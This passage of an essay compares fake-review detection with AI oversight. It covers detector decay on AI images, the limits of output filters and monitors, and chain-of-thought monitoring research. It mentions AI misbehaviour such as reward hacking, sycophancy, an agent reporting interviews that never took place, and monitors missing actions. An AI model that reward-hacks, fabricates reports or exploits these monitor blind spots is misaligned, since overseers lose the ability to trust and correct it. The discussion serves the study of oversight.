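NeurIPS partly avoided the problem by forbidding the machine writing itself. It also put the burden of proof on authors. The 123 who could still save their papers had to provide a version history, including a draft from before they used AI, and show that the AI had added no new substance. That is reasonable to ask for a research paper, but people don't keep drafts of product reviews. ICLR, another large AI conference, is more cautious. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, it uses detectors only to select papers for people to examine, not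 as evidence.

Hullman also describes the objection that the contest between detectors and AI text is endless, because the text keeps shifting towards whatever passes. She accepts that authors may work on avoiding the detector instead of improving their research, but she considers the large number of questionable papers the bigger threat at present. A conference can benefit from a detector that works for a year or two, even if it eventually fails.

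### Images on X

The clearest decline over time comes from images. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected 10,866 AI-generated images posted on X between 2023 and 2025. They identified these mainly from Community Notes, which X's users write to correct misleading posts. They added the same number of authentic images that people had posted with misleading captions, and tested three specialised detectors and three general AI models. The table gives the catch rates they report for four of the six:

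| Detector | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialised) | 75% | 39% |
| B-Free (specialised) | 71% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B (general) | 82% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general) | 61% | 46% |

False alarm rates changed little but were high throughout, averaging between 15% and 31% across the six. By late 2025, RINE was right only 54% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%.

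These results are strong evidence against leaving a detector unchanged for years, but weaker evidence that detection must fail, because Chrysidis and colleagues did not retrain any of the detectors. Text classifiers that failed on GPT-5 recovered after retraining. The general models may also have seen some of the older images in training, which would exaggerate their decline. The decline looks smoother than the collapses in text detection, but each figure averages six months of images from many generators, so a sudden drop on one generator might not show.

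The detectors analyzed only the image, but the people writing notes could also consult other sources. One contributor exposed a fake by comparing the building in it with satellite pictures of the supposed location. This kind of check doesn't depend on the quality of the image, but it takes time. The median time to a first note on an AI-generated image was 11.7 hours.

### The warning about output inspection

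Some researchers doubt output inspection for reasons unrelated to reviews. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' mistakes by looking at outputs alone, and that testing before release cannot cover everything an agent might do. It calls for people to supervise agents while they work.

*The Two Boundaries* (2026) goes further, arguing that a content filter cannot decide semantic properties, which concern what a text means or does rather than how its words look. It also argues that a separate monitor is bound to miss things, and that these misses add up when an agent takes hundreds or thousands of actions per task. False alarms also add up, since a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 will flag 63% of harmless 1,000-action tasks if its mistakes are independent.

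These are good reasons not to rely on a filter alone. But a filter can be useful without being right every time, as email filters are, and a long task gives a monitor more chances to notice something wrong. A missed case matters more when the potential harm is greater. A single destructive action by an agent with access to a company's systems could be a disaster, whereas fifteen million unwanted emails a day are a nuisance.

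Reviews support the warning most when an output reports something that happened elsewhere. If an agent writes a program to sort a list, anyone can run it and see whether it works, regardless of who wrote it. But if the agent reports that it interviewed 20 customers, the report may read equally well whether or not the interviews took place. Reading it more carefully would help little, as with a review. The overseer needs a record of the calls, just as a platform needs a record of the purchase.

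Another similarity is that Trustpilot has far too few specialists to read every review, and AI companies may soon have far more output than their staff can read. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI systems with limited human effort, including systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. It also identified no research on extending human oversight to very large volumes of output, such as the code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

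### What developers can see

The main reply is that a developer can inspect more than outputs. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and the developer can have another model read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why this may help. Training mostly rewards the final answer and doesn't judge the reasoning directly, so the reasoning may contain things that training has discouraged the model from showing in its answer, such as an intention to misbehave. Similarly, a forger words a review carefully because readers will see it, but may neglect the pattern of accounts behind it.

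OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In almost every setting, a monitor given the model's reasoning did substantially better than one given only its actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor. When the researchers asked a model follow-up questions about what it had done, its new reasoning was more informative than its answers.

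A monitor can be less capable than the model it watches. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor the stronger o3-mini for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. A weaker overseer with access to the model's reasoning may therefore still be good enough, even if overseers fall behind as models improve, as the argument from reviews suggests they will. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI already uses this kind of monitoring.

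This evidence is substantial, but it comes largely from OpenAI's tests of its own models, and the 2025 evaluations cover models only up to GPT-5. OpenAI warns that the results may not carry over to misbehaviour in real use. Monitoring also worked poorly on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Two large training runs did not noticeably make the models harder to monitor, but OpenAI says more training or different training could. A developer could then lose its best evidence when it moves to a new model, much as a new model can remove the signals a text classifier relies on.

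A developer has this evidence only for models that it runs itself. If someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computers, the developer sees neither the reasoning nor the output. A regulator, a business customer or a website that receives an agent's work usually has only the finished product and whatever records it can demand. Their position is much closer to a review platform's, so the argument from reviews applies much more strongly to them than to the developer.
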